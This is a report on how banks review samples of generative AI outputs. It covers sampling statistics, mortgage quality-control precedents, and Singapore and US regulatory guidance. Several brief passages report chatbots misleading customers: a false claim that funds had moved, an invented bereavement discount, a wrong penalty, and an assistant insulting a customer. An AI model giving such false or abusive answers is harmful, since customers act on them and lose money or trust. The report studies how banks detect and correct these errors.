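# Human review of sampled generative AI outputs in bank operations

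## What a review sample can tell a bank

Sampled review of generative AI is a form of quality control in which bank staff regularly read a sample of the system's outputs and record the errors they find. The outputs are the answers, summaries and letters that the software writes on request, usually using a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. The review can show how often errors occur and what kinds they are. It comes too late to stop most of them, because staff mostly read the sample after a customer or colleague has already used the outputs.

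Banks review samples of AI outputs because they cannot read them all. NatWest Group, a British bank, reported that retail customers used its digital assistant Cora 12.9 million times in 2025. Reviewing every use for two minutes would take 430,000 hours, a year's work for about 270 people. Generative AI handled only some of those uses, but the bank says it powered 21 kinds of customer task in Cora by the end of the year, up from four.

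### Three uses and their errors

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a framework by staff of the US bank Wells Fargo, divides generative uses into summarising a given text, answering questions from documents that the system looks up, and writing first drafts. Examples are a complaint summariser, a customer chatbot and a drafting tool for staff. NatWest has uses of all three kinds. Besides Cora, NatWest Group describes models that help sort retail complaints and draft letters to customers, and an internal tool that staff use to summarise documents and draft text.

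For the chatbot, an output is the answer a customer reads. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), a report on trials at ten banks, gives the example of a customer who asks what it costs to withdraw early from a 12-month fixed deposit. The chatbot replies that the customer forfeits 60 days of interest and cites the relevant paragraph of the deposit terms. If it had wrongly said 30 days, a customer might have withdrawn early because of the answer. In Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023), Erie Meyer, then chief technologist of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, described a real complaint from a customer who paid a fee because a chatbot had promised that funds had moved when they had not.

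A chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly to the customer who asked, as Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out. A reviewer who compares such an answer with the published terms will pass it, because only the customer's record shows the mistake.

The complaint summariser's output is a short note made from the transcript of a call. Its reader is usually a member of staff who did not hear the call and has no reason to doubt the note. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn of subtle inaccuracies, where a text captures the general trend but badly misstates the details, especially financial figures. A summary might record one disputed charge when the customer named two, or leave out the agent's promise of a refund by Friday, so that nobody sends the refund.

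Drafting tools produce internal emails, marketing copy, and first versions of policy documents, and a poor draft tends to harm whoever receives it next. American Banker's *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI-generated 'workslop'* reports on a Stanford study of 1,150 US employees, 40% of whom said they had received polished but empty AI-generated work in the past month. They estimated that they lost nearly two hours to each instance. The employees came from many industries, however, and Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, told American Banker that she had seen little of this in her work with banks. A draft procedure with an invented approval limit would do more harm than wasting time if colleagues followed it.

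The 30-day penalty and the invented limit are hallucinations, meaning statements that are false or that the source contradicts or does not support. The missing refund promise is an error but not a hallucination, since the summary contains nothing untrue. Definitions of hallucination vary, and the count varies with them. FINRA, the US body that oversees securities brokers, defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's example of a hallucination rate counts answers with "fabricated or unverifiable" information, which would include a true statement that nobody can verify. A later section covers the scoring rules for such cases.

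Unequal treatment is harder to see because a single answer can look fair. A bias indicator is a measurable sign that outputs treat groups of customers differently without a legitimate reason, and finding one requires comparing outputs. One bank in the Hong Kong trials asked its chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one customer attribute, such as age or gender. It replaced any mention of the attribute in the answers with a placeholder, then compared more than 500 results for similarity, clarity and tone. Consistently curter replies to older customers would be a bias indicator.

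A bank decides how closely to check each use of generative AI by its risk tier, which the bank assigns based on how much harm an error could do and how far the system acts alone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would base the rating on how much the business relies on the output, what an error would cost the business, how complex the model is, and whether the necessary controls are feasible. A chatbot that quotes penalties directly to customers would normally be in a higher tier than a tool that drafts emails for staff to edit.

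### Approval, user reports and sampled review

A person can catch an error before anyone relies on the output, when a user notices something wrong, or in a later review.

Approval before release means someone reads the output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues include this among their controls, with certified subject experts reviewing every output before the bank uses it for a decision. Approval is the only one of the three checks that can stop a wrong figure before it does harm, provided the approver has the source to hand and time to consult it. It suits the drafting tool, whose user has to read the draft anyway, but not a chatbot that answers in seconds. Approval also reveals little about the system as a whole, because three wrong dates in a month will seem like isolated mistakes unless someone counts them.

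Banks differ over where they need this much control. Zach Wasserman, chief financial officer of Huntington Bank, told American Banker that outputs a bank must rely on exactly need "lots of control", while others are recommendations for a person to look over. According to American Banker's *Can banks trust large language models?*, the Spanish bank BBVA will not use language models in critical applications where a single mistake is unacceptable unless they meet its requirements. Approval gets harder still with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text. Participants at a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, 2026), a panel of US financial regulators, noted challenges with keeping a person in the loop for them.

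Users can in principle report an error in any output, and their reports can arrive within minutes. They are more likely to report errors that are conspicuous or that leave them worse off. When a customer of a Romanian bank told its AI assistant that he was wasting his time with it, the assistant called him an idiot. He made the exchange public and the bank changed the system, as Observator News reported in *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România i-a spus unui client "idiotule"*. PYMNTS recounts how Air Canada's chatbot invented a retroactive discount for bereaved passengers. The dispute began when the airline refused a passenger's claim for the discount, and a Canadian tribunal later ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

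If the chatbot had wrongly told him that no discount existed, he might never have made a claim, and the airline might never have learned of the error. Customers do not report wrong answers that they believe. They are even less likely to report errors by the complaint summariser, because they know what was said on the call but do not normally see the summary.

Sampled review can find errors that nobody has noticed, because reviewers do not wait for a complaint. Banks already use it elsewhere. In *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop*, Morgan (2025) gives the example of credit card applications, which a computer could process from start to finish. A person still reviews decisions past certain thresholds or checks a sample of the algorithm's results. Morgan works for Pega, which sells automation software to banks, but the practice he describes is ordinary. Review continues after launch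 because the systems' outputs vary and tests before launch cover only the questions that the testers thought of. NIST, the US standards institute, calls monitoring after release crucial because AI systems behave variably and unpredictably.

### The steps of a sampled review

A review begins with a list of the outputs the bank will sample from. Linford & Co, a US audit firm, quotes the accounting profession's definition of audit sampling, under which every unit in the population must have a chance of selection. An output missing from the list has no chance of being selected. If the chatbot's log omits conversations that customers abandoned, the review will miss some of the chatbot's worst conversations and understate the error rate. A bank that keeps records of only some interactions, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow as a control on misuse, has already drawn one sample before the review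 starts, and it needs to know how those interactions were selected.

The bank then chooses the unit that reviewers will judge: a whole conversation, one answer, or one claim within an answer. Suppose 100 conversations contain four answers each, and each answer makes five claims. Ten of the 2,000 claims are false, each in a different conversation. The error rate is then 10% of conversations, 2.5% of answers, or 0.5% of claims. All three figures are correct, so an error rate reported without its unit is of little use.

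Judging single claims takes longer but shows exactly what is wrong. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, a set of test data for AI-generated claims about contact-centre calls, instruct human annotators to break claims into smaller parts. They address a difficulty that also arises when AI summarises complaints. Reviewers can check in the transcript whether a fee was £35, but there is often no agreed answer about how the customer felt or what caused the problem.

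The bank then draws the sample. In a random sample, every output has a known chance of selection. For example, a bank might number all the answers its chatbot gave in March and have a computer pick 500 at random. The chances need not be equal. A bank can draw more heavily from conversations about disputed payments than from questions about branch hours, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall rate. If the outputs aren't labeled by subject, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to group similar texts and drawing from each group.

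A targeted sample consists of outputs that someone has reason to suspect, or that would do serious harm if wrong. Another bank in the Hong Kong trials used a model to decide whether information from a background check was about the right customer. The bank set an uncertainty threshold, and compliance experts reviewed the cases the model flagged as ambiguous.

Reviewers then fill in a scoring sheet, which works best with a few questions that have definite answers. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) uses three yes-or-no questions: whether the summary covers the customer's issue, whether it captures what the agent committed to do, and whether it is true to the conversation. The second question would lead reviewers to catch the missing refund promise, which they could miss if asked only about false statements. Reviewers can still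 make mistakes with a clear sheet. On 522 cases, a language model answering the same three questions did better than the human annotators on almost every measure when both were compared with an expert auditor.

Reviewers log each finding with the output, its source and the type of error, so that someone else can check the judgement and count similar cases. Finally, the bank corrects the error for the person it affected and fixes the cause, which may be an outdated fee table or a badly worded instruction to the model. It may also need a look-back, a search through past outputs for every other customer who received the same wrong information.

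### Measuring a rate and finding errors

A bank may want a sample to show how often the system errs, or to find the errors so that staff can correct them. A random sample gives a good estimate of the error rate but is a poor way to find the errors themselves.

Suppose the chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a month and 1,000 of them are wrong. The bank draws a random 2%, which is 2,000 answers. Wrong answers are as likely to be selected as right ones, so the sample will contain 20 wrong answers on average, or 1%, which is the true error rate. The number will vary by chance, and might be 14 one month and 27 another, but the bank can roughly estimate the chatbot's error rate by reading a fiftieth of its answers.

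Customers still have the other 980 wrong answers. Doubling the sample would double the work and find about 20 more, leaving 960. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error in the sample, and any they overlook add to the number remaining. A sample may also miss rare errors entirely. If only ten of the 100,000 answers misstate a particular penalty, about four in five samples of the original size will contain none of them.

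If several of the 20 errors share a cause, the bank can use them to find and correct others. For example, if 15 of them quote last year's overdraft fee, the bank can correct the fee table and search the log for every answer that quoted the old amount. It can then reach hundreds of customers whose answers were not in the sample. The bank can't search this way for errors that have no common cause.

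A targeted sample finds more errors for the same amount of reading. Suppose the reviewers instead read 2,000 fee answers that were followed by a customer complaint, and 300 are wrong. The bank can now correct 300 answers, compared with 20 from the random sample. But the 15% error rate is for fee answers that drew complaints, and the bank can infer almost nothing from it about the other 98,000 answers. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for examiners at the US supervisor of national banks, allows examiners to use a judgmental sample, in which items are chosen by judgement, to inform their conclusions. But they cannot draw an inference about the entire population from a judgmental sample, as they can from a statistical one.

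An automated judge can score every output rather than a sample. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority reports that a language model analysed every case narrative in a set, where traditional sampling had covered "only a fraction". But automated scores contain errors, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues hold that a bank must always have people evaluate a sample to establish how far off the scores can be.

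## Mortgage file reviews, a sampling rule older than generative AI

US mortgage lenders were checking samples of their finished work long before they used generative AI. The Federal Housing Administration insures mortgages against default, and in a handbook, FHA (2006), it told lenders to review a representative sample of their loans, each within 90 days of closing. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from US lenders, has similar rules with exact sample sizes. These rules are a close precedent for reviewing AI outputs because they also cover work that a firm produces in bulk and checks afterwards.

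A reviewer checks the file of a closed loan to decide whether the lender should have made it. Fannie Mae's *D1-1-01, Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) requires the review to establish whether the loan met the eligibility rules, whether the documents support the decision, and whether the property is acceptable collateral. If tax records show a lower income than the application did, the lender must reassess the loan using the lower figure.

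### Random and targeted files

Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to select loans at least once a month. They have 90 days from the month they paid out a loan to select it, review it, hear any rebuttal and report the result. For the random sample, each lender can take 10% of the month's loans or calculate a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision. Either way, reviewers must read the whole file.

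The second option means, roughly, that the estimated defect rate should fall within two percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. To achieve this, a lender needs to review about 190 files if it expects 2% of loans to be defective, and about 460 if it expects 5%. A later section works through the formula.

The 10% method generally means less work for smaller lenders, and the statistical method for larger ones. Fannie Mae's *QC sampling* (2021) notes that lenders making up to 3,500 loans a year generally use the 10% method, while the statistical one tends to suit larger lenders. The current rule attaches a "statistical statement of six months" to the statistical sample, which appears to mean that lenders pool half a year of reviews to reach the required precision. If so, a lender expecting 2% defects needs 190 reviews every six months, or 380 a year. The 10% method would require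 the same number at 3,800 loans a year, which is close to Fannie Mae's figure.

A small lender learns much less from reviewing 10% of its loans. With 200 loans a year, it reviews 20, and even if all 20 are clean, the true defect rate could be as high as 14%. A fixed percentage is easy to follow and audit, but the precision of the resulting estimate depends on how many loans the lender makes.

Lenders must also draw a targeted sample, which Fannie Mae calls discretionary. It must cover both areas where the lender expects more errors and loans with a high risk of fraud, including early payment defaults, where the borrower falls behind soon after closing. Fannie Mae lets the lender choose the size of this sample. FHA requires lenders to review all early payment defaults, although Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the agency has created a permanent exception.

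Fannie Mae and FHA both loosened their rules in 2026. Lenders also review some loans before closing, when they can still correct them, and Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) abolished the 10% minimum for those reviews. Lenders may now design that sample around their own risks, though Fannie Mae can impose a minimum if the sample is inadequate. The announcement also limited reverification to the random sample. In reverification, the reviewer checks facts such as income again with an outside source. FHA used to require a physical field review of the appraisal for a random sample of at least 10% of the mortgages in quality control. ABA Banking Journal's *FHA ends field review requirement for certain mortgages* (2026) reports that these field reviews are now optional.

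Fannie Mae kept the random post-closing sample and its required size. Lenders calculate their defect rate from this sample, and it now also gets the most thorough checking. A bank reviewing a chatbot could divide its effort the same way, looking up the customer's record for every randomly chosen answer and using quicker checks for the targeted ones.

### From defects to a defect rate

Lenders sort defective loans by severity. They can define most of the severity classes themselves, but Fannie Mae reserves the highest for loans whose defects made them ineligible for sale to it. For at least that class, lenders must set a target defect rate "as reasonably low as possible", compare their results with it every quarter, and reconsider it every year.

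In an example from Fannie Mae's *Gross vs. net defect rates* (2022), a lender makes 1,000 loans in January and reviews a random 100. Five have a significant defect, so the gross defect rate is 5%. The lender resolves three of the five before its final report, for instance by finding a missing document, so the net defect rate is 2%.

Fannie Mae regards the gross rate as the true measure of quality across all the loans, because the lender has corrected only the ones in its sample. The other 900 loans probably contain about 45 more with significant defects, all unresolved. A bank could easily understate a chatbot's error rate in the same way, by leaving out the answers it has corrected. If reviewers find five wrong answers in a sample of 100 and staff write to three of the customers, the chatbot's error rate is still 5%.

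The only good reason to remove a finding from the count is that the reviewer was wrong. If a rebuttal shows that a document reported missing was in the file all along, the loan never had that defect, and the gross rate overstates the problem. A single net figure leaves out both these false alarms and the real defects that the lender has fixed. A bank that logs the two separately can remove the false alarms and still count the corrected errors.

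The defect rate excludes targeted files. If the same lender also reviewed 50 loans from a broker it distrusts and found defects in 15, combining the two samples would give 20 defects in 150 files, or 13%. At that rate, more than 130 of January's loans would be bad, compared with the estimate of about 50 from the random sample. The combined rate would also fall as soon as the lender stopped reviewing that broker's loans, even if loan quality had not improved.

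Managers receive a written report of the results every month. Under Fannie Mae's *D1-1-03, Lender Quality Control Reporting* (2026), the report describes how the lender chose each sample and gives the number and share of eligible loans reviewed. It also summarises the results of the random and targeted reviews and shows at least three months of defect trends. A lender that confirms a loan it sold was ineligible has 30 days to tell Fannie Mae. Lenders must keep their review records for at least three years.

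When reviews reveal a trend, the lender also needs a written plan of action. According to Fannie Mae's announcement, since April 2026 the plan no longer has to name the root cause or the people responsible. Banks reviewing AI outputs have more reason to keep recording the root cause, because a look-back often depends on it.

### What the reviews find and what they miss

Fannie Mae illustrates its method with an example lender that reviewed 160 of the 16,409 loans it made between March and May 2021. Reviewers found five significant defects, and one remained after corrections. Fannie Mae scales these up to an estimated 513 ineligible loans at the gross rate, before corrections, and 103 at the net rate, after them. The example doesn't measure how often real lenders make errors, but it shows how uncertain an estimate from a few defects can be. With five defects in 160 files, the true gross rate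 could be from about 1% to 7%, so the number of ineligible loans before corrections could be below 200 or above 1,100.

An opinion piece in American Banker, *Go From 10% to 100% to Ensure FHA Loan Quality*, cites an audit by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), FHA's parent, that found serious failures in half of 284 loans. In some, the lender had not properly documented the source of the borrower's closing funds or had not properly assessed the borrower's other debts. Unless the auditors drew the 284 loans at random, that rate cannot be extended to other loans, though the piece invites readers to imagine the result if auditors had reviewed every loan.

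The inspector general made a narrower and more convincing objection, that HUD's statistically valid sample of loans might include too few on which the insurance fund had already paid claims. HUD could address this by adding a targeted sample of those loans, without reviewing every file.

Reviewers also overlook defects in files they have read. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Loan Quality Auditors Told to Tighten Up Reviews* reports an audit that found HUD's oversight of lenders adequate except for two loans that its reviewers had apparently missed. Two loans are too few to estimate how often reviewers miss defects, but they show why someone has to recheck files that a reviewer has passed.

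Fannie Mae requires this second reading when a lender hires an outside firm to do its reviews. Fannie Mae's *D1-1-02, Lender Quality Control Staffing and Outsourcing of the Quality Control Process* (2026) requires the lender itself to recheck at least 10% of the files the firm reviews each month, including some in which the firm found nothing wrong, and to report how often it agreed. If the firm passed 95 files and three of them contained defects, a recheck of nine would catch at least one defective file about a quarter of the time. One month's recheck shows little, but within a year the rechecks would very probably catch a firm that kept missing three a month.

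Fannie Mae also checks the loans it buys. Fannie Mae (2019) describes a statistically valid random sample of new deliveries and an additional targeted sample, so a second organisation with its own money at stake may read a file that the lender passed. Chatbot answers have no buyer to check them, so a bank would have to arrange a second reading itself, with people who don't report to the team that runs the chatbot. Fannie Mae requires lenders' own reviewers to be similarly independent of the staff who produce, underwrite and close loans.

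### How bank examiners sample

Government bank examiners face the same choice between measuring and searching, and the OCC's sampling handbook lets them infer an overall rate only from a statistical sample. If an examiner draws 60 loans at random from 6,000 and finds three with faults, the examiner can estimate that 5% of the 6,000 are faulty, with a range of roughly 1% to 14%. If the examiner instead picked 60 loans from a branch with a poor record, three faults would be evidence about that branch's controls, and the bank would have to correct them, but the examiner could not use them to estimate a rate for all 6,000.

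In *Sequential Sampling for Homogenous Assets for Low-Risk Institutions* (1995), the Office of Thrift Supervision told examiners of savings institutions to begin with 15 loans and stop if they found no exceptions. If they found any, they were to enlarge the sample until the number of exceptions was within tolerance or had reached four.

This saves much reading, but a clean result is weak evidence. Even if one loan in ten were faulty, 15 random loans would all be clean about a fifth of the time. The agency reserved the method for similar loans at low-risk institutions, where examiners already had grounds to expect few problems. A bank could reasonably use it for an internal drafting tool, but it would be a poor choice for a new chatbot with no track record.

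### Where a chatbot differs from a loan file

Most questions in a mortgage review can be answered from documents and written rules. A tax transcript shows the borrower's income, and Fannie Mae's rules determine whether the loan was eligible. Some chatbot answers can be checked the same way, such as the penalty for closing a deposit early. But if a customer asks whether to repay a loan or build up savings, two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the answer left out something important, so the error rate will depend partly on who reviewed the sample. The bank also has to decide for itself what counts as the most severe error, whereas a mortgage lender can start from loans that were ineligible.

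A bigger difference is that a bank or its supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while mortgage rules change on announced dates. Lenders had three months before the changes of April 2026 became compulsory. Pooling six months of chatbot reviews would hide a change of model. If the error rate was 1% for five months and 7% in the sixth, with equal numbers of answers and reviews each month, the pooled rate would be an unremarkable 2%. Banks would do better to record the model version with every output and start a new count whenever it changes. Similarly, Fannie Mae requires mortgage samples to include loans from every automated underwriting system a lender uses.

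The 90-day cycle is also too slow. At 100,000 answers a month, the chatbot in the earlier example could give about 300,000 more before a report reached anyone who could fix it.

Fannie Mae now has separate rules for lenders that use AI to make loans for sale to Fannie Mae or to service them. Orrick's *Fannie Mae issues AI and machine learning governance framework* (2026) describes the April 8 letter, which requires written policies on these systems, including for risk management, and took effect after 120 days. The random sample is still drawn from all of a lender's loans, including those where software read the pay slips. Reviewers can therefore catch an AI error that made a loan ineligible, but a chatbot's bad advice to an applicant may not appear in the loan file.

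The 10% rule would be the hardest part to carry over to generative AI. For NatWest's Cora, reading a tenth of the uses in 2025 would still take about 27 people a year. The statistical option needs far fewer, because the number of reviews barely depends on how many outputs there are. But its margin of two percentage points is too wide for a chatbot that is usually right. At 100,000 answers a month, a sample with that margin could not reliably distinguish a 1% error rate (1,000 wrong answers) from a 3% rate (3,000).

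## Singapore: random samples or full checks, by risk level

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) ties the amount of human review to the risk of each use instead of a fixed percentage. Ten banks, including DBS, OCBC, HSBC and JPMorgan, produced it with the consultancy Accenture. It is dated May 2025, though a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann, *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, gives the handbook's publication date as 24 March 2026. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, supported the work, but the handbook is industry guidance and not a rule.

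The banks pooled their experience of more than thirty uses, from transcribing calls to writing code. They then matched the most common risks with nine groups of controls, which they call guardrails. Human review is one of the nine, along with measures such as automatic output filters and buttons for users to report wrong answers.

### Three controls on human review

Under Control 7.1, a bank designates an employee to check whether outputs meet the bank's standards for quality and safety. Depending on the risk of the use, the employee reviews either a random sample or every output, which is called a "full scan".

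The reviewer need not be independent of the team that runs the system. For document summaries, the Association of Banks in Singapore suggests sending a periodic sample to the system's owner or to a relevant expert. Fannie Mae does not let mortgage lenders organise their reviews that way. Its rule is sensible because an owner who reports errors is reporting on their own work. The handbook does recognise the value of outsiders in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and notes that a team other than the developers often does this.

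Control 7.2 covers high-risk uses. The bank defines its own risk levels and how much control each one needs, whereas the US method in the next section has four predefined tiers. For high-risk uses, the bank sets up a procedure for trained experts to validate the outputs against written criteria. It also documents what the reviewers did and the results.

Suppose a system extracts the names of a company's owners for a money-laundering check. An expert compares each name with the source document, accepts or corrects it, and records the decision. If the record shows 400 acceptances in a month and no corrections, either the system was right every time or the expert had stopped looking closely. The bank could find out which only by having some of the 400 checked again, and the control doesn't require that.

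Under Control 7.3, doubtful outputs go to a higher level for investigation. The procedure should include contacting users, where applicable, to correct what the system told them or decided about them. If a reviewer found that the chatbot had quoted a penalty of 30 days' interest instead of 60, the bank would have to write to the customer who received that answer. A look-back at earlier outputs would fit the control's purpose, but the banks did not specify one.

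Besides sampling, the association describes having people check facts when the system prompts them, much as one bank in the Hong Kong trials sent ambiguous background checks to its compliance experts. This makes good use of the experts' time, but it depends on the system detecting when its output is uncertain. The association lists overconfidence, where models present uncertain or false information as fact, among the main risks of generative AI. A random sample could include confident wrong answers that the system would never send to an expert.

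### Sorting uses by risk

The association suggests basing a system's level of supervision on factors such as materiality, impact, subject matter, data sources and complexity. For example, it says a system that directs users to forms may need only periodic human oversight, while one that approves reimbursements may need comprehensive monitoring.

The two also differ in how likely anyone is to notice an error. A customer whom the chatbot sends to the wrong form will usually find out on opening it, while one who is reimbursed by mistake has little reason to report it. The handbook doesn't list likelihood of discovery as a factor, but its list is open-ended, and a bank would do well to add it. Doing so would move the complaint summariser up a risk level, because the staff who read the summaries did not hear the calls.

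The risk of AI document summaries depends on how staff use them. Summaries for everyday internal work may carry very little risk, but the association rates the risk as high when staff use summaries or extracted data for decisions with compliance implications, such as underwriting or customer identity checks. For very high-risk uses, it suggests that the system's owner or the user check all the extracted data.

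Most customer chatbots fall between forms and reimbursements in risk. An answer about the penalty for closing a deposit early doesn't move money, but a customer may act on it the same day. The association says that uses that are client-facing, complex or a significant business risk may need the full range of guardrails, which could mean a person checking every output. Reading the 100,000 monthly answers in the earlier example at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of 25 people.

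That cost affects whether a bank should launch the chatbot at all. The association advises banks not to go ahead with a use they cannot afford to run responsibly. If a chatbot needed full review and saved the work of only 15 people, the bank would be better off without it. In practice, a bank would probably restrict what the chatbot may answer. For instance, it could send questions about penalties to staff and review a sample of the chatbot's answers to the rest.

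Besides its cost, full review may miss errors because it is hard to stay alert when almost every answer is correct. Each of those 25 people would read about 190 answers a working day, and at an error rate of 1%, only about two of those answers would be wrong.

### Sample size, frequency and the meaning of "before deployment"

The handbook doesn't set a sample size for random sampling. Two banks could follow Control 7.1 and each run a chatbot with 100,000 answers a month and a true error rate of 1%. If the first bank reads 20 random answers a month, it will find no errors in about four months out of five. If the second reads 2,000, as in the earlier example, it will almost certainly find some every month. The first bank's managers would see mostly clean reports and could easily conclude that their chatbot was better.

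The handbook also does not specify how often to sample. "Periodic" could mean weekly or yearly, so a bank would have to choose the interval based on how quickly errors cause harm and how often the system changes.

It has no threshold for the error rate either, so a bank must set its own. The association does recommend contingency plans for when a system's key metrics drift too far, such as returning to manual work or to an older version of the model. A bank could make the error rate from its human review one of those metrics. Suppose it reads 500 random answers a month and stops the chatbot from quoting fees if more than ten are wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, the sample would exceed that limit by chance in only about one month in 75. At 3%, it would exceed the limit in almost nine months out of ten.

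Automated metrics could not replace the human count here. For summaries, the association suggests measuring semantic similarity, which is how close a summary's meaning is to its source's. A summary that changed a £35 fee to £53 would probably score almost as well as a correct one.

Control 7.1 is also unclear about when the review should happen. Its purpose is to make sure that outputs meet the bank's standards "before deployment". In software, deployment normally means putting a system into use, so the control could describe a single test before launch. It could also mean checking outputs before they reach anyone, in which case random sampling would let most of them through unread. The control doesn't clearly call for recurring review of a system already in use on either reading.

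Other parts of the handbook do cover review after release. The association recommends reviewing periodic samples of document summaries, and it allows a person to check every output of a high-risk system "either in real time or after the fact". Control 7.3 involves contacting users to correct an output, which would make no sense if all review came before release. The advice is clearest on code, where the association recommends that people review everything the model writes before the code goes live and periodically review samples to improve the model. The most sensible interpretation is that a bank should review outputs both before and after release, but a bank that only tested its chatbot before launch could still claim to have followed the wording of Control 7.1.

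### The regulator's bank review and toolkit

In 2024, before the handbook appeared, MAS reviewed how selected banks manage AI, and it published its recommendations on 5 December. According to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, they covered the oversight of AI, the systems and processes for managing its risks, and its development, validation and deployment. MAS wanted other financial institutions to adopt the good practices it had found. The review now matters mostly as the starting point for formal guidelines, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed in November 2025.

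The draft asked institutions to assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. The law firm Hogan Lovells says reliance covered both the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight in the process it supports. This could lead to circular reasoning. A bank might rate its complaint summariser as low-risk because a member of staff reads every summary, and then sample few of them because the risk is low. But that reader cannot spot a missing refund promise without going back to the call, so the oversight that lowered the rating may offer very little protection.

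According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, the draft said institutions using human oversight should allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after many decisions in a row. Both could affect the reviewer with 190 answers a day. The draft also called for documented interventions and review processes, and for tests of generative AI with particular attention to problems such as hallucinations and bias.

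MAS released a toolkit on managing AI risk on 20 March 2026, while it was considering responses to the draft. The toolkit covers generative AI, AI agents and older kinds of AI. It came out of Project MindForge, an industry initiative that MAS supports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the consortium behind the toolkit has 24 members, including banks, insurers and capital market firms. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes three handbooks, one for executives, one with detailed instructions and one with case studies of individual institutions.

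The case studies document the institutions' experiences and the lessons they drew, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. For a bank planning its own sampled review, the most useful facts from another bank would be the type of use, the share of outputs reviewed, the scoring rules and the number of errors found. The number of errors is hard to interpret without the other three facts. For example, a bank that reported 12 errors in a quarter might have an excellent system or might have reviewed only 50 outputs.

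### The Guidelines of October 2026

MAS issued the final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They set out what the regulator expects of all financial institutions and cover all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* lists testing, human oversight and monitoring among the controls that institutions should apply and regularly review. The extent of these controls should depend on the institution's exposure to risk, as it does in the banks' own handbook.

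The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential or client information, are enough where poor AI performance is unlikely to have a material adverse impact on the institution, its customers or other stakeholders. Examples include drafting and proofreading emails, summarising notes of internal meetings and designing marketing materials. A bank could presumably leave such outputs out of its sampled review.

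The examples need some care because the risk depends on the likely impact. A new background colour on a leaflet is harmless, but a misstated savings rate could mislead thousands of customers. Similarly, an email telling a borrower how much to repay carries more risk than one about a meeting room. A bank that exempted all emails and marketing would miss the riskier cases. It could instead exempt only text that contains no rates, fees or promises to customers.

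MAS expects stricter scrutiny of AI in activities with a high impact on customers, such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting. It also wants greater attention to bias in these activities, since unfair outputs could deny people access to financial services. A later section describes tests for such bias that compare similar customers.

Institutions remain accountable for AI that a third party develops or operates. According to The Business Times, an institution that cannot reduce the risks of such a service to a level it accepts should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it. Access to outputs is therefore an important contract term for sampled review, because a bank that buys a chatbot but cannot obtain the transcripts cannot sample them.

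The Guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, institutions must meet the expectations on oversight by the board and senior management, and on the systems for identifying AI and assessing its risks. These systems include an inventory of AI uses. The inventory determines what a bank can review, just as the list of outputs does for a single system. If a department starts using a summariser that isn't in the inventory, nobody will assign it a risk tier or sample its summaries.

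The second phase has a deadline of 7 October 2028 and covers controls over the life of a system. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, places human oversight, evaluation and testing in this phase. This order makes sense because a bank has to know how risky a use is before it can decide how much to review. But a chatbot already in service will answer customers for up to two years before the expectations on human oversight apply to it. A bank could start reviewing a small random sample now and use the error rates to check the risk ratings it must have ready by 2027.

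## United States: four risk tiers and no fixed sample size

In April 2026, US bank regulators updated their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. They left out generative AI and AI agents because, as the OCC put it, these are "novel and rapidly evolving". In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, which sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers.

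After the April exclusion, the guidance still covered a conventional model that predicts which borrowers will default, but not a chatbot that answers those borrowers' questions. The OCC (2026) said the agencies would soon issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on topics including generative AI. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

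The OCC issued its framework on 4 November with a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, including tools that summarise complaints. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### The four tiers

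The table follows Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), another law firm's briefing. The tiers and examples are illustrative, and banks do not have to adopt them.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, wholly or partly on its own; high financial or customer impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Payment agents; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
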